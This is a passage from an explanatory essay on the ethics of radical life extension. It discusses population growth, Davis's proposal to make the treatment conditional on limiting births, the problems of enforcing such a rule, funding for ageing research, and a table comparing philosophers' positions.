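| Population when the treatment arrives | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 80 years later | 20 billion | 15 billion |
| 160 years later | 20 billion | 10 billion |

The whole burden falls on people who are under 30 when the treatment arrives. A man of 60 with three grown children gives up nothing, unless he wants to start a second family. A tax on older users would spread the burden more fairly, and Harris suggests an "immortality tax" as one way to control population. He also mentions sterilisation, and a scenario by the biologist Tom Kirkwood in which people give up their immortality when their second child is born.

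Davis defends his condition with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows a government to restrict people's liberty in order to keep them from harming others. Overpopulation would harm people who could not afford the treatment or did not want it. He adds that users would have consented to the limit by choosing treatment. He denies that being forced to choose would harm them, because not getting everything one wants is not a harm. If it were, he argues, laws against drunk driving would harm drunk drivers. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) concedes that limits on births would be very hard on people who want longer lives, but argues that denying them those lives would be at least as hard.

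The argument from consent works only if people have no prior claim to the treatment. If a hospital set broken legs only for patients who promised to have no more children, nobody would think the patients had freely agreed. Davis suggests that people may have a right only to the medical help they need to reach a normal lifespan. But, as with Callahan's age limit, the drug that keeps a woman alive at 150 may be the same drug that saves her from a heart attack at 50. The condition would then apply to care she is entitled to even on Davis's view. The state could not avoid this by waiting until she turned 80 to impose the condition, because by then she would have had her children.

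Davis leaves enforcement aside in that article. Temkin thinks that restricting births in villages around the world would take an enormous global bureaucracy, which might be undesirable even if it were possible. If the treatment required regular doses, the state could cut off parents who broke the rule, but their children would then lose them decades earlier. A fine would be milder, but the rich would just pay it. *Proposal for population balance in the age of longevity*, a forum post written from Bangladesh, supports a similar condition but admits that the burden would fall unevenly on men and women and that unplanned pregnancies would have to be handled differently. It also raises the fear that rich countries would end up with both long lives and children, while poorer ones were shut out of the treatment or faced enforcement without the benefit.

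In their later paper, Davis and Davoudpour reject the objection that radical life extension is probably wrong because societies will probably fail to limit births. They argue that this objection is serious only if people would otherwise have too many children, and their projections suggest that a life expectancy of 120 would require no limit on births if birth rates matched those of rich countries.

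### Paying for the research

People who are too old to benefit from a cure can still help pay for one. Kuruc and Manley recommend this to donors who care as much about future people as about those alive now. In 2022, the US National Institutes of Health gave $390 million of its $45 billion budget to the division that studies the basic biology of ageing. Kuruc and Manley think the subject is neglected partly because ageing is too slow and familiar to frighten people. Delaying it also doesn't feel like solving a whole problem, the way curing cancer would, and few donors expect to benefit themselves.

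The neglect of ageing research does not prove that more money would achieve much. De Grey's figure of 100,000 deaths from ageing a day allows a rough comparison with malaria. If charities can prevent a death from malaria for about $5,000, ageing research would match them if every $500 million brought a complete cure forward by one day. At that rate, bringing the cure forward by a year would cost about $180 billion, or $3.6 billion a year for fifty years. Nobody knows whether research could do that well. The comparison leaves out the higher incomes that Kuruc and Manley expect, which would favour research, and the risk that the research fails, which would favour preventing malaria. Lewis's principle also favours preventing malaria, because most of the people who die from it are small children.

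People may donate to research on ageing without settling any of this first. They may support an opera house without proving that it is the best use of their money, and research on ageing is at least as respectable a cause. It is much harder to say whether they should prefer it to other charities. That depends on how much sooner a cure would come with their donations, and on whether longer lives would add to human welfare or only move it from new people to existing ones.

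### What each position recommends

| Position | For the person offered the treatment | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Total view on a full planet (Singer in 1991) | Good for her, but slightly worse for the world if later years are less happy | Only if later years are as good as a new person's |
| Priority for those with less (Lewis) | Decline, if someone new would live the years | No |
| Average and critical-level views | Take it | Yes, if the added years are good |
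| Living people first (Harris) | Take it if she values her life | Yes, with limits on births if necessary |
| Renewal through children (Kass, Jonas) | Accept a natural lifespan | No, but prevent early deaths |
| Self-giving love (Moeller and colleagues) | Declining is reasonable | Be wary of what it would do to society |
| Forced Choice (Davis) | Take it and limit her family | Yes, on the same condition |

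People who disagree about the last column can still agree on much of how to act. Nearly all of them would want to prevent deaths at 40, and few would force the treatment on anybody or mock a person who refused it. Someone who takes the treatment can address several of the objections by working longer, giving up a senior post after ten years and supporting a tax on land she owns.

She can also decide how many children to have without waiting for a law. A childless woman who lives to 160 accounts for as many years of life as a mother of two who dies at 80, if we count half of each child's 80 years as the mother's. The childless woman will also have no grandchildren to add more years. Lewis would still prefer the mother's family, because more people share the same years.
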